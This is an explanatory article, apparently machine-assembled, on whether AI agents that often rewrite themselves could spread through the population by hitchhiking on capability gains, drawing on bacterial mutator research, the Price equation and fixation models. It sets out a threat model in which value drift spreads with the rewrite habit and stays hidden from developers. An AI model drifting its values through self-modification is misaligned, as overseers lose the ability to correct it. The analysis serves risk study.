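# Selection for self-modifying AI agents through hitchhiking on capability gains

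## What would it mean for self-modification to spread by hitchhiking?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running code, editing files, searching the web, or calling other programs. Most current agents consist of a language model with ordinary software around it, and some can edit themselves. Suppose that these agents differ in how often they do so. An agent that often rewrites itself tries more changes and so finds more improvements. Its developers, or an automated process they set up, keep the improved versions and copy them. Each copy inherits both the improvement and the tendency to self-modify that led to it. After enough rounds, most agents in use rewrite themselves often, although nobody chose them for that, and any changes the rewriting made to their values have spread too.

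The idea comes from microbiology. A *mutator* is a gene variant that raises the mutation rate throughout the genome. Most mutations that have an effect are harmful, but mutators sometimes take over a laboratory population because they are in the same cells as the rare beneficial mutations they caused. Geneticists call this *hitchhiking*. For AI agents, the idea is still an analogy supported by some mathematical models and partial experiments. No published experiment has tested the whole process.

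An agent's *rewrite rate* is how often it changes its own code, instructions, memory or weights. *Value drift* is change across an agent's successive versions in what it aims at or refuses to do. A *value-guarding agent* avoids or limits changes to itself so that it keeps its values. The worry with AI is that agents with high rewrite rates will displace value-guarding agents.

### Selection, lineages and linkage

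In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin set out the usual conditions for natural selection, which Arthur (2026) quotes in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*. Individuals in a population must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations. These conditions are not specific to genes. Hendrycks (2023) applied similar ones to AI agents in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*: agents differ in algorithms, data and computing resources, new ones can build on earlier versions, and the more accurate, cheaper or more self-preserving ones are more likely to replace the rest.

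Hitchhiking requires a population, so improvement alone is not enough. Arthur discusses a combination lock, borrowed from Richard Dawkins, with 23 wheels of 26 letters each. Guessing whole combinations at one per second would take about 10²⁵ years on average to find the right one. If each correct wheel stays put once found, the search takes about ten minutes. This happens in a single lock, with no population and no copying. The same is true of an agent that edits itself and keeps the edits that work. It may become very capable, and its values may drift a long way, but its rewrite rate cannot spread without a population.

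Arthur also points to a limit on how much variation is useful. When each round of change destroys the gains from earlier rounds, nothing accumulates. An agent that rewrote everything about itself each time, including its readiness to rewrite, would pass on very little for selection to act on.

A *lineage* is an agent or organism together with all its descendants, and a mutation is a heritable change that arises in a lineage. Under *direct selection*, a trait becomes more or less common because of its own effect on the success of its carriers. Weinreich, Sgouros and colleagues (2026), in *Wanted*, give the example of an RNA virus whose copying enzyme lacks proofreading. If the lack of proofreading also makes the enzyme faster, every virus with that enzyme benefits, whatever mutations follow. Under *indirect selection*, a trait becomes more or less common because of other changes associated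 with it. Mutators are mostly under indirect selection. According to *Selection on mutators is not frequency-dependent*, they generally bring no advantage of their own, except perhaps in some viruses, and spread through a lasting association with mutations elsewhere in the genome.

How long the association lasts depends on *linkage*, the tendency of two features to be inherited together. In a strictly asexual organism, linkage is complete because offspring inherit the whole genome, so a mutator stays with the mutations it caused. Sexual reproduction can separate them. In *Mutator dynamics in sexual and asexual experimental populations of yeast*, Raynes, Gazzara and Sniegowski (2011) found that one mutator became more common in asexual diploid yeast and less common in sexual yeast, although the mutator's harmful side effects alone could explain the decline.

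AI agents can be copied whole or in part. Copying a whole agent keeps its capability gain and its tendency to self-modify together, as happens when an asexual microbe reproduces. But a developer can also copy one useful function into another agent, which transfers the gain without the tendency to self-modify.

### What an AI agent copies and what it rewrites

An agent has two parts that can change. The *weights* are the numbers inside the language model, learned during training. The *scaffold* is the code, prompts and tools around the model that make it an agent, and it can also include notes that the agent saves for later sessions. Rewriting a scaffold means editing files, which takes little computing power and leaves the model unchanged, and anyone with a backup can undo it. Rewriting weights means further training, which takes more computing power and has effects that nobody can work out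 simply by looking at the changed numbers.

Either part can carry a lineage. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list prompts, memories, tools, code, policies and adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a model) among the things that can persist from one version to the next. They cite a system called Continual Harness, in which an agent refines its prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run and can combine this with updates to the model itself. They say the question to ask about such a system is whether it can "become a lineage".

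Not every copy helps self-modification spread. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) classifies the ways a language model can reproduce by what the offspring inherits and where variation comes from. Copying the weight file exactly introduces no variation, so a model copied this way cannot evolve. Variation arises when, for instance, a model makes mistakes while writing the text that trains its successor, or someone copies the weights and then trains the copy on altered data. The event that matters for hitchhiking is therefore a rewrite whose result becomes the parent of later versions. The copy might be a new running instance, a branch in a code repository, the next release of a product, or a download that another company adapts.

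We also need a measure of copying success. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) measures it by the amount of computing resource that humans allocate to a program's descendants. The paper also defines a heritable trait strictly: if a program has the trait, so does every successor it could design. A high rewrite rate may well fail that test, since a program that often rewrites itself can design a successor that doesn't. Lewontin's recipe requires only a correlation between parent and offspring, which is a much weaker condition.

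The comparison with mutation is loose in another way. According to Harris, DNA mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, whereas an AI designs its successors on purpose, and they may have little in common with their parent after one generation. We therefore learn less about an agent by counting its rewrites than we learn about a bacterium by counting its mutations.

The spread of self-modification also depends on where agents' readiness to rewrite themselves comes from. Suppose a thousand agents run on the same model. If their readiness comes entirely from the shared weights, they all have it equally, so selection among them can't favor it, and any competition would have to be between models. If it comes from the scaffold, such as an instruction to review and improve one's own code after each task, agents on the same model can differ in it. The same is true of values. Refusals trained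 into the shared weights stay the same in every lineage as the scaffolds diverge, though a changed scaffold can still affect when those refusals are triggered.

### The Price equation

An equation from George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory, keeps these effects apart. In the notation of Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, slightly shortened, it reads:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

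Here z is the value of a trait in one agent, and Δz̄ is the change in the population's average from one round of copying to the next. Relative copying success, w, is the number of copies an agent leaves divided by the average number, so w averages 1. Δz is the change in the trait from an agent to its copies, and E is the average over all agents in the parent round. In words, the change in a trait's average equals the covariance of the trait with relative copying success, plus the average change in transmission weighted by that success.

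The new average is E(w(z + Δz)). Subtracting the old average, E(z), leaves E(wz) − E(z) + E(w Δz). Because w averages 1, the first two terms equal E(wz) − E(w)E(z), which is the covariance of w and z.

The equation follows from definitions alone, so it predicts nothing. Gardner reports that critics have likened it to a footballer who, asked how the team will win, answers "by scoring more goals than the other team". Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to be told exactly that. The equation defines what counts as selection and puts everything else in the transmission term. The covariance equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of a straight line fitted to copying success against the trait, so selection contributes nothing if rewrite rate doesn't vary or has no relation to copying success.

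In an invented example, a population starts with ten rewriters and ten guards. Each guard leaves one copy. Three rewriters find an improvement and leave two copies each, six change nothing important and leave one each, and one breaks itself and leaves none. The ten rewriters therefore leave 12 copies, an average of 1.2 each, compared with 1 for the guards. The next round has 22 agents, 12 of them rewriters, so the rewriters' share rises from 50% to 54.5%.

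To put this into the equation, let z be 1 for a rewriter and 0 for a guard. Rewriters leave 1.2 copies on average and the whole population leaves 1.1, so w averages 1.2/1.1, or about 1.09, among the rewriters. The covariance is 0.5 × 1.09 − 0.5, or about 0.045. This is the whole increase in the rewriters' share, because nobody switched type and the transmission term is therefore zero. If the advantage persisted, rewriters would make up 86% of the population after ten rounds. Selection on the habit is indirect, because the six rewriters that found nothing did no better than the guards. We can't tell this from the equation, because a habit that helped each of its carriers directly would give the same covariance.

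The result changes if every working agent adopts one of the improvements, but not the habit of rewriting, before copying starts. The ten guards then leave 20 copies and the nine rewriters that still work leave 18, so the rewriters' share falls to 47.4%. Because every working agent now has the gains, the rewriters differ only in their *load*, the success they lose through harmful changes to themselves.

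Representing values requires a second trait, a score that equals 1 when an agent has exactly its original values. Suppose guards stay at 1, each round of copying lowers the score of every rewriter lineage by 0.1, and the score has no effect on copying.

| Round | Rewriters' share | Rewriters' score | Average score | Change through transmission | Change through selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
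| 0 | 50.0% | 1.0 | 1.000 | | |
| 1 | 54.5% | 0.9 | 0.945 | −0.055 | 0 |
| 2 | 59.0% | 0.8 | 0.882 | −0.059 | −0.004 |
| 3 | 63.3% | 0.7 | 0.810 | −0.063 | −0.009 |

In the first round, the fall comes entirely from transmission, because values drift within the rewriters' lineages and selection has no differences in values to act on. From the second round on, lineages differ in their values and those with drifted values leave more copies, so drifted values hitchhike too. The transmission term therefore covers value drift within a lineage, while the covariance term covers both the spread of the rewrite rate and the further shift in the population's values as the drifted lineages multiply.

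*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) also models the two channels, selection and learning, separately. One lineage, with share q of the population, already behaves in the best way, p. The other behaves in some way f. The gap between the population's average behaviour and the best is then (1 − q)(f − p). Selection shrinks the first factor by raising q, and learning within the other lineage shrinks the second. As the lagging lineage learns, the two lineages become more alike and selection between them weakens. Because both channels change the average, an observer who knows only that the average has changed cannot tell which one caused it. Telling them apart requires records of descent, which Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep for prompts, memory states, tool libraries and adapters.

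### Four links in the claim

Rewriting and value drift can spread together in this way only if four conditions hold at once. Rewriting could spread with only the first, second and fourth, but the third would make its spread a safety problem.

1. The rewrite rate varies among agents and passes to their copies. That coding agents can edit their own code does not settle this, because an agent may inherit better code without inheriting any greater readiness to change it. Selection may also work the other way. In Hintze's populations of very small language models it made copying more exact, and Hintze notes that a language model, unlike any organism, can bring its own mutation rate down to zero.

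2. The rewrite rate stays attached to the gains it produces. Copying agents whole favours this. Shared code, merged models and agents that learn from one another work against it, as in the example where everyone took over the improvements.

3. Rewriting for capability also alters values. There is more than one way this could happen. Values that make no difference to copying might simply decay, as unselected text did in Hintze's lineages. Or a single change might affect both capability and values. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* draws the contrast with farm animals, whose breeders selected for traits that left human control over reproduction intact, whereas selecting AI for cognitive capacity may erode control. That is a stronger tie than genetic linkage, because no reshuffling of parts can separate two effects of one change.

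4. The cost of those alterations does not cancel the advantage. In the example, developers who noticed altered behaviour and deleted two of the rewriters' twelve copies would bring them back to one copy each, level with the guards. They would have to notice early, though. If the drift stayed hidden for ten rounds, rewriters would already be 86% of the population, and deleting one copy in six from then on would only hold them there.

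## How do mutator genes spread in microbes, and what stops them?

Alfred Sturtevant argued in 1937 that because most mutations that have an effect are harmful, selection should keep removing any gene that causes more of them. Raynes and colleagues trace the distinction between direct and indirect selection on mutation rates to the same paper. Motoo Kimura (1967) and Egbert Leigh (1970) then showed that selection on mutation rates depends heavily on *recombination*, the exchange of genetic material between individuals, which breaks the linkage that hitchhiking needs. Galeota-Sprung (2020), in *The Evolution of Genetic Systems*, estimates that hitchhiking lasts two generations on average when recombination is free.

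Experiments on laboratory bacteria, which mostly reproduce without exchanging genes, had meanwhile suggested how a mutator could win. In 1951 Atwood and colleagues found that in cultures of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, the descendants of one fitter cell take over, and are later replaced by the descendants of a still fitter one. When they grew two distinguishable populations together, the larger displaced the smaller after a delay, because it had more cells in which the next beneficial mutation could occur. A higher mutation rate should give a population the same kind of advantage as a larger size.

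### One hitchhiking event, step by step

The process is easiest to follow in the long-term evolution experiment (LTEE), which Richard Lenski began in 1988. Its 12 populations of *E. coli* descend from a single strain, live on a limited supply of sugar, and never exchange genes. *Changing Mutation Rates*, a page on the LTEE website, gives rough figures for each stage.

First, a repair gene breaks. *E. coli* has a dozen or so large genes that can raise the mutation rate when they stop working. The protein made by one of them, *mutS*, helps correct mismatched bases after the cell copies its DNA. The enzyme made by another, *mutT*, destroys a damaged building block before it can get into the DNA. Such a break occurs in between 1 and 10 of every million cells per generation. The cell grows no faster, but it and its descendants now mutate about 100 times as often. The LTEE researchers call such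 cells hypermutators.

Mutations then become more common in that lineage, but they reduce its fitness only slightly. The original strain makes about one error per 10 billion base pairs copied, and its genome has about 5 million base pairs, so it averages 0.0005 mutations per cell per generation. A hundredfold increase raises this to 0.05, so about 19 in 20 hypermutator offspring still carry no new mutation. Only a fraction of the new mutations are harmful, so the lineage's mutational load, the fitness it loses to them, is only about 1%.

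Even a 1% disadvantage is enough to eliminate most hypermutators, but new ones keep arising, and the two processes balance when hypermutators make up between 0.01% and 0.1% of the population. Eventually one of them acquires a beneficial mutation, and its descendants outgrow all other cells until they make up the whole population, which geneticists call a *selective sweep*. Because each descendant inherits the entire genome, including the broken repair gene, that gene is *fixed* by the end of the sweep, meaning that every cell has it.

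Hypermutators are unlikely to win any one sweep. If they make up 0.05% of the population and each is 100 times as likely as a normal cell to produce the next winner, together they produce it about 5% of the time. But adapting populations go through many sweeps. Over 14 of them, the chance that hypermutators win at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or slightly more than half. After that they are hard to displace. At just 1% of the population they have an even chance of producing the next winner, and at 50% the odds are 100 to 1 in their favour.

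According to the University of New Mexico's *Mutation Rate Evolution*, the usual causality is reversed here, and adaptation "indirectly and haphazardly adjusts mutation rate". Nothing in this sequence adjusts the rate to the population's needs.

### Competition between mutators and normal cells

By the early 1970s, several experiments had shown mutator strains of *E. coli* outcompeting otherwise identical strains, but had not ruled out that the mutator gene simply made cells grow faster. *Competition Between High and Low Mutating Strains of Escherichia coli* (Chao and Cox, 1983) tested this by repeating the experiments with more frequent sampling. It used *chemostats*, vessels where fresh medium flows in and culture flows out at the same constant rate. Each vessel held about 12 billion cells, which competed for glucose and divided about every 2.4 hours.

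Eleven chemostats started with different ratios of *mutT* mutators to normal cells (the *wild type*), from roughly equal numbers down to about one mutator per million. In the seven that started above 7 mutators per 100,000 wild-type cells, the mutators' share changed little for about 60 generations and then rose steeply. In the four that started below that ratio, the wild type took over after a longer wait, about 84.5 generations on average. Swapping the marker genes that distinguished the two strains did not change the pattern.

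The delay is the best evidence against a direct advantage, because a gene that sped up growth would have raised the mutators' share from the start. Chao and Cox also estimated the gene's own effect at −0.24% per generation, too small to tell apart from zero. Once either strain began to win, it gained about 16% per generation, and this rate was practically the same for both. They concluded that both strains produced similar beneficial mutations, but that the mutators produced more of them.

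The delay before beneficial mutants took over also gives an estimate of how common they were in each strain at the start. A beneficial mutant that gains about 21% per generation on its own strain increases its relative numbers by a factor of e^(0.21 × 60), or about 300,000, in 60 generations. If it took that long to dominate the mutators, there must have been about one such mutant per 300,000 mutator cells at the start. The longer delay for the wild type implies one per 50 million. Fewer than 300,000 mutators in a chemostat would therefore probably include no beneficial mutant. That number corresponds to a starting ratio of about 3 per 100,000, close to the observed cut-off of 7 per 100,000. The agreement is less exact than it looks, because the delay and the growth advantage are both in the exponent, so small errors in either cause large errors in the estimate.

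The hitchhiking is easier to see with a transposon, a stretch of DNA that can move to new places in the genome and disrupt genes there. *E. coli* strains carrying the transposon Tn10 also win in chemostats only when they start above a certain ratio to their competitors. Whenever they win, a piece of Tn10 has moved to a new site within the same short region of the genome, but no such move is detectable when they lose.

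Mutators may gain on the wild type over several rounds of adaptation. Chao and Cox applied a model that P. R. Painter published in the 1970s to their own figures. It predicts that the mutators' rise stops once the wild type also acquires a beneficial mutation. Starting from one mutator per 1,000 wild-type cells, the first round would raise the ratio to about one per five, where it would level off. A second round would raise it another 200-fold, to 40 mutators per wild-type cell. Chao and Cox saw the ratio level off in some chemostats, but they did not count this as support for the model because bacteria stuck to the walls could have caused it.

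### Must a mutator already be common?

The cut-off in these experiments led to a widely held view that selection favours mutators only when they are common enough to produce a beneficial mutation before the wild type does, and works against them when they are rarer. Later experiments in *E. coli* and yeast found similar cut-offs. If this view is right, a new mutator should be at a disadvantage until something else makes it common.

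Yevgeniy Raynes and Daniel Weinreich rejected this view in *Selection on mutators is not frequency-dependent*. They simulated asexual populations of 10 million in which mutators mutated 100 times as fast as the rest, harmful mutations were 100 times as frequent as beneficial ones, and each mutation raised or lowered fitness by 10%. Single runs reproduced the threshold, with mutators dying out when they started rare and taking over when they started common. But when Raynes and Weinreich averaged at least 100,000 runs at each starting frequency, the mutators' share increased however rare they had been at the start.

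A single mutator in a population of 10 million took over with a probability of 0.00056, some 5,600 times the 1-in-10-million chance for a single copy of a gene that has no effect. If n mutators each have a 0.00056 chance, the probability that at least one lineage takes over is 1 − (1 − 0.00056)ⁿ. This formula matched the simulations at every starting frequency, so starting with more mutators did not change each one's chance of taking over.

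The formula also shows why experimenters would see a threshold. The last column below gives the chance that the mutators would lose in all five replicates of an experiment.

| Mutators at the start, out of 10 million | Chance that mutators take over | Chance that they lose in all five replicates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 99.7% |
| 100 | 5% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 43% | 6% |
| 10,000 | 99.6% | almost 0 |

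Selection favours mutators in the 100-mutator populations, but they usually lose by chance, so with few replicates selection appears to act against them. Chao and Cox had even fewer replicates. Closest to their cut-off, mutators won in one chemostat that started at 11 per 100,000 and lost in one that started at 6.3 per 100,000. The simulations showed the same apparent threshold for an ordinary gene that directly raises success by 1%, even though selection favours such a gene when it is rare.

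I think the simulations settle what the threshold means, but not whether mutators are favoured in any particular population, since that depends on the mutation rates and effects put in. They are consistent with the observation that common mutators are hard to dislodge, because a large group has many chances to spread even if each member's chance is constant. But they also mean that a mutator's rarity is not reassuring, since a population that keeps producing rare mutators, as every LTEE population does, gives them many chances to spread.

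### Mutators that arose on their own

Chao and Cox added mutators to their chemostats, but in the LTEE mutators arose on their own and took over some populations. Sniegowski, Gerrish and Lenski reported the first cases in 1997, in *Evolution of high mutation rates in experimental populations of E. coli*. Three of the 12 populations had evolved mutation rates about 100 times the original. In lecture slides, Sniegowski (2017) dates these changes to generations 2,500, 3,000 and 8,500. By generation 50,000, six populations had become mutators.

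Maddamsetti and Grant (2020), in *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, used DNA sequences sampled over time to identify which repair genes broke, and when. Mismatch repair broke in four of the six populations, and a broken *mutT* came to dominate in the other two. The earliest lasting changes appeared within 3,000 generations and the latest at about 34,750. They infer from this pattern that the broken genes probably spread by linkage with highly beneficial mutations. Unlike in the chemostats, nobody compared the mutators' growth with that of an otherwise identical strain when each sweep began.

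The lineage with the highest mutation rate doesn't always take over. In one of these populations, Ara+6, a lineage with a broken *mutS* gene and an exceptionally high mutation rate appeared early. It survived at low frequency beside a larger lineage with a broken *mutT* gene and was extinct by generation 20,000.

The benefit to the population was also modest. Wiser and colleagues estimated in *Long-term dynamics of adaptation in asexual populations* (2013) that a hundredfold rise in the mutation rate sped up adaptation less than twofold. The likely reason is *clonal interference*, competition between lineages that carry different beneficial mutations at the same time. Lineages that never exchange genes can't combine their gains, so all but one eventually die out, and many of the extra beneficial mutations are lost with them. A higher mutation rate still improves a lineage's own chance of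 surviving this competition, so a mutator can become universal while making the population only slightly better at adapting.

According to Maddamsetti and Grant, a few beneficial mutations in the mutator populations also carry large numbers of nearly neutral ones with them. In the population Ara−3, more than 100 mutations became fixed in one sweep at around generation 45,000. These nearly neutral mutations are the closest thing in the bacterial experiments to value drift that doesn't affect how successfully an agent is copied. We can't tell from bacteria whether rewrites of AI agents produce similar neutral changes.

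### Can mutators build on one another?

If one broken repair gene can hitchhike, a second might do so once the first is fixed in the population, and the mutation rate could climb in steps. Gentile and colleagues tested this in *Competition between high- and higher-mutating strains of Escherichia coli* (2011). The strains in Sniegowski (2017)'s second set of slides match this design. A single mutator with about 100 times the normal mutation rate competed against a double mutator with about 4,500 times the normal rate, using the same setup as Chao and Cox's experiment. The double mutators could displace the single ones. As in the earlier contests, the result varied with the starting frequency, and Raynes and Weinreich attribute this variation to the small number of replicates.

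The second step can also happen without engineering. *Quantitative analysis of relationship between mutation rate and speed of adaptation* describes an antibiotic experiment that began with an *E. coli* strain with one gene already disabled. Under selection for resistance, mutations in other genes repeatedly raised the strain's mutation rate further.

It is uncertain how far this could go. Sniegowski's slides describe a "mutation rate catastrophe hypothesis", in which mutators accumulate until the mutation rate threatens the population's survival. This is partly because the harm from a higher mutation rate takes time to develop, while a hitchhiking mutator needs only one beneficial mutation to spread. It is also partly because a gene that lowers the rate will most likely arise in a cell already carrying harmful mutations, which the gene can't remove. The slides' evidence for the full catastrophe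 comes from simulation. The experiment with double mutators shows that a second increase in the mutation rate is possible, but it is far from showing that the increases would continue until the population died out.

### Recombination

Kimura and Leigh predicted that recombination should stop hitchhiking, but no one tested this experimentally for decades. Raynes and colleagues ran the first test in yeast and found that a mutator spread without sex and declined with it. They made the mutator by deleting *MSH2*, a mismatch repair gene, which raised the mutation rate about 60-fold, and started each population with the mutator at roughly 50%. After 150 generations, the mutator was close to fixation in seven of the ten asexual populations of diploid yeast, which has two copies of each gene per cell.

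The contrast with the sexual populations fits the prediction, but recombination may not explain all of it. The mutator also declined in all ten asexual populations of haploid yeast, which had no recombination. Haploid cells have only one copy of each gene, so harmful mutations take effect immediately. The sexual populations were exposed to the same harm because they passed through a haploid stage each time they formed spores. The mutator declined by about 7% per generation in the sexual populations, against 3% in the asexual haploids. Deleting a mismatch repair gene also makes spores less likely to survive, according to *Evolutionary Significance of Fungal Hypermutators*, which further complicates the comparison.

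Galeota-Sprung and coworkers got closer to isolating the effect of recombination. They used *E. coli* set up to exchange genes through *conjugation*, in which one bacterium passes a stretch of DNA to another. They compared two versions of the strain that could both conjugate, but one lacked two genes that normally block the process, so it exchanged DNA about 100 times as often. Neither version had to go through a different life stage, which removes the main difficulty with the yeast. For each version, they introduced mutators with a disabled *mutL*, a mismatch repair gene, into five populations at each of two starting frequencies.

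When *mutL* mutators started at 50%, they approached fixation within 80 generations in the low-exchange populations. In the high-exchange populations, their share rose and fell erratically, and only three of five had reached fixation 500 generations after the low-exchange ones. When mutators started at 5%, they succeeded in four of five low-exchange populations and two of five high-exchange ones. The mutator directly reduced growth in the low-exchange strain but not in the high-exchange strain, so this difference alone would have favored mutators in the high-exchange populations.

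Frequent conjugation made no visible difference to a second mutator, which had a disabled *mutS* and about the same mutation rate as the first. It swept to fixation in all the high-exchange populations. Galeota-Sprung suggests that the gene's position explains the difference. Conjugation starts at fixed points on the chromosome, and genes further along are less likely to get across before the transfer breaks off. *mutS* lies much further from such a point than *mutL* does.

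Computer simulations supported this explanation and showed why position matters. Conjugation can separate a mutator from its beneficial mutations in two ways. It can move a beneficial mutation into a normal cell, or it can replace the broken repair gene in a successful mutator with a working copy. The second was much more effective. Conjugation reduced hitchhiking most when the transferred stretch was just long enough to include the repair gene. Longer transfers were less effective because a broken gene that moved to a new cell could bring its beneficial mutations along. Transfers that missed the repair gene helped only if they covered a large part of the genome, since a beneficial mutation could be anywhere.

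This last point depends on bacteria transferring DNA whether or not it is useful. Developers who copy a single function from one AI agent to another choose it because it is useful, so their sharing might block hitchhiking more effectively than conjugation does.

Recombination may be one reason mutators aren't more common in nature. Chao and Cox cite two surveys of natural bacteria, which found mutators in 4 of 110 isolates and 1 of 408. Raynes and colleagues report that as much as a third of the DNA in some bacterial genomes may have come from other organisms, but say the load of harmful mutations could equally explain the low rates. The prediction is clearer for species that always reproduce sexually, such as humans. A human mutator gene stays linked to the mutations it causes only briefly, and *Dynamics of mutators of arbitrary dominance in humans* predicts that selection will act against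 it. However, researchers have found, or suspect, large numbers of mutators in infectious bacteria, pathogenic fungi and many cancers, according to *Selection on mutators is not frequency-dependent*.

### Very large populations

The outcome in yeast also depends on population size. In relatively small asexual populations, a mutator quickly hitchhikes to fixation. This takes longer in larger populations, as expected from clonal interference, because more lineages carry beneficial mutations at once and the mutators have to outcompete all of them. In very large populations the wild type wins, even though the mutators still produce beneficial mutations at a higher rate.

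The proposed explanation combines clonal interference, the mutators' extra load of harmful mutations, and the existence of a few rare mutations with very large benefits. In a small population, the wild type may never produce one of these rare mutations in the time available, so a mutator's higher mutation rate is valuable. A very large wild-type population will probably produce one anyway. If both types have mutations of similar value, the higher mutation rate gives mutators less of an advantage, and their extra load can decide the outcome.

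Mutators can still win in large populations, as they did in Chao and Cox's chemostats, which held 12 billion bacteria. What counts as "very large" depends on the supply of beneficial mutations, how much the best ones increase fitness, and how much the mutator reduces it. By analogy, a large number of AI agents that rarely rewrite themselves might together find most of the improvements that a rewriter would, but the yeast result doesn't show how many agents that would take.

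### When beneficial mutations run short

Hitchhiking needs a continuing supply of beneficial mutations. In a constant environment, the most beneficial ones tend to get used up first, and adaptation in the LTEE has slowed over time. The mutator's harm to fitness remains, however. Eventually, removing part of that harm improves fitness about as much as the next available beneficial mutation would, and an *antimutator*, a gene variant that lowers the mutation rate, can then spread.

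*Mutation rate dynamics in a bacterial population reflect tension between adaptation and genetic load* (Wielgoss et al., 2013) describes an LTEE population in which the repair gene *mutT* broke and two lineages then independently acquired changes that cut the mutation rate by about half. These changes reduced the fitness lost to harmful mutations from about 1% to about 0.5%. Maddamsetti and Grant's sequences date the *mutT* change to about generation 26,250 and the two compensating changes, both in the repair gene *mutY*, to about 28,750 and 32,250.

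The mutation rate remained far above the original. The LTEE researchers suggest that selection may achieve a partial reduction more easily than a complete one. Halving a hundredfold increase removes half the fitness loss and still leaves the lineage producing beneficial mutations 50 times as fast as the original strain. A full return would recover the other half-percent of fitness but give up nearly all of that advantage, which is a net disadvantage while the population is still adapting. Alternatively, the rate may have fallen because the first jump overshot the rate that selection favoured, even without any change in the supply of beneficial mutations.

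The mutation rate fell further in three other mutator populations. It fell most in Ara−2, where it returned to or near its original level. The fault there was an extra copy of a short repeated sequence in *mutL*. Cells gain and lose such repeats fairly often when copying DNA, so this fault was easier to reverse than most. The repaired version became fixed at about generation 42,250. The fault had first appeared at generation 2,250, about 40,000 generations earlier, so a mutator can last a long time before it is lost.

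A high mutation rate can also limit how well a population adapts. Sprouffske, Aguilar-Rodríguez and colleagues (2018) found this in *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli*, after growing populations with four mutation rates, up to 100 times normal, for 3,000 generations. So the mutation rate that spreads by hitchhiking is not necessarily the one at which a population does best.

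An environment that keeps changing would renew the supply of beneficial mutations and give mutators repeated chances to spread. Leigh analysed this case in 1973, and Chao and Cox relate it to their own results. After each change, lineages with higher mutation rates spread the most. Once they have adapted, they decline faster because they keep producing harmful mutations. Over many changes, the mutation rate whose gains most exceed its losses spreads, and longer stable periods between changes make that rate lower.

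## How strong is indirect selection, and at what mutation rate does it stop?

Mutators took over some of the populations described so far, failed to in others, and in a few cases became less common again thousands of generations later. A short calculation explains most of these outcomes. It estimates how likely mutators are to produce the next sweep, then subtracts the harm from their extra deleterious mutations.

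### The race

Suppose that mutators make up a share f of an asexual population and mutate r times as fast as the other cells. If every beneficial mutation has the same chance of success, the mutators produce the next sweep with probability

rf / (rf + 1 − f)

At 1% of the population and r = 10, this is 0.1/1.09, or 9.2%. With r = 100 it is slightly more than half, the roughly even chance mentioned earlier for the LTEE's hypermutators.

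When f is small, the denominator is close to 1, so the probability is about rf. A new mutator is one cell among N, so it takes over with a probability of about r/N. A neutral variant, one with no effect on success, takes over with probability 1/N. Dividing the mutator's probability by the neutral variant's gives the *scaled fixation probability*, which here is about r. Selection favours a variant when this number is above 1 and works against it when it is below 1.

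A new mutator lineage changes in size before a sweep occurs. Most lineages die out by chance, on average within about ln(N) generations, or 16 in a population of 10 million. But about one in t lasts for t generations, and by then it has about t cells. The average size across all lineages, including extinct ones, therefore stays at one cell, and the result is still r.

In *The Fixation Probability of Rare Mutators in Finite Asexual Populations*, Wylie, Ghim and colleagues start from the same race formula but find that it often fails to match simulations. They doubted it because it leaves out the population size, the size of the benefit and the proportion of mutations that are beneficial. If the population doubles and the mutators' share stays the same, the formula predicts no change in their chances. In the simulations, strong mutators mostly had independent chances of success, so doubling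 their number did help. They were limited by drift and their own load of harmful mutations, and competition from mutations in normal cells made little difference.

### Adding the load

Let Ud be the rate of harmful mutations per genome per generation in normal cells. A mutator's rate is rUd, which is Ud(r − 1) higher. The extra mutations reduce the mutator's fitness by this same amount, however mild or severe they are, as slides by the geneticist Michael Lynch show. If each mutation lowers fitness by s, selection removes it at a rate of s per generation, so a mutator cell ends up with Ud(r − 1)/s more harmful mutations than a normal cell. Multiplying this number by s gives a total loss of Ud(r − 1), so milder mutations reduce fitness just as much overall because they last longer. In sexual populations the loss is only 2s times as large, because recombination separates the mutator from the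 harmful mutations it causes as well as from the beneficial ones.

Now let T be the average wait between one successful beneficial mutation and the next. During a wait of t generations, the load shrinks a mutator lineage by a factor of e^(−Ud(r − 1)t). If sweeps happen one at a time and at random, some waits are much shorter than T and some are much longer. Averaging over them gives

scaled fixation probability ≈ r / (1 + Ud(r − 1)T)

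This leaves out a further reduction that matters only when the extra load is nearly as large as the gain from a beneficial mutation.

For a mutator, the expression is above 1 exactly when r − 1 > UdT(r − 1), which simplifies to UdT < 1 whatever the value of r. UdT is the average number of harmful mutations that a normal lineage acquires between two sweeps. If UdT is 0.1, the expression is 5.3 for a tenfold mutator and 9.2 for a hundredfold mutator. In this case the expression cannot exceed 1/UdT, or 10, because strong mutators succeed only if a sweep comes unusually early. If UdT is 2, the expression is 0.53 for a tenfold mutator, so selection works against the mutator.

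Wylie and colleagues reach the same condition by comparing what a lineage can expect to gain and lose from mutation. A harmful mutation loses the lineage one individual, which would almost certainly have left no lasting descendants anyway. A beneficial mutation that sweeps gains it the whole population, N. If beneficial mutations arise at rate Ub and each sweeps with probability P, the expected gain exceeds the expected loss when N × P × Ub is greater than Ud. But N × P × Ub is also the number of successful beneficial mutations per generation, which is 1/T, so the condition is again UdT < 1. Selection can therefore favour mutators even though nearly all the mutations that affect fitness are harmful.

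By analogy, the figure to measure in AI agents is how many harmful rewrites a typical lineage makes between one widely copied improvement and the next. A rewrite counts as harmful here only if it reduces how often the agent is copied. A rewrite that changes an agent's values without reducing copying adds nothing to the load and doesn't slow the spread of rewriting. Testing each rewrite before keeping it would reduce the load, which would make it easier for selection to favour a high rewrite rate.

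### Population size

Since T is shorter in larger populations, the condition UdT < 1 implies a minimum population size. Raynes, Wylie and colleagues (2018), in *Sign of selection on mutation rate modifiers depends on population size*, give it as

N_crit ≈ Ud / (P × Ub)

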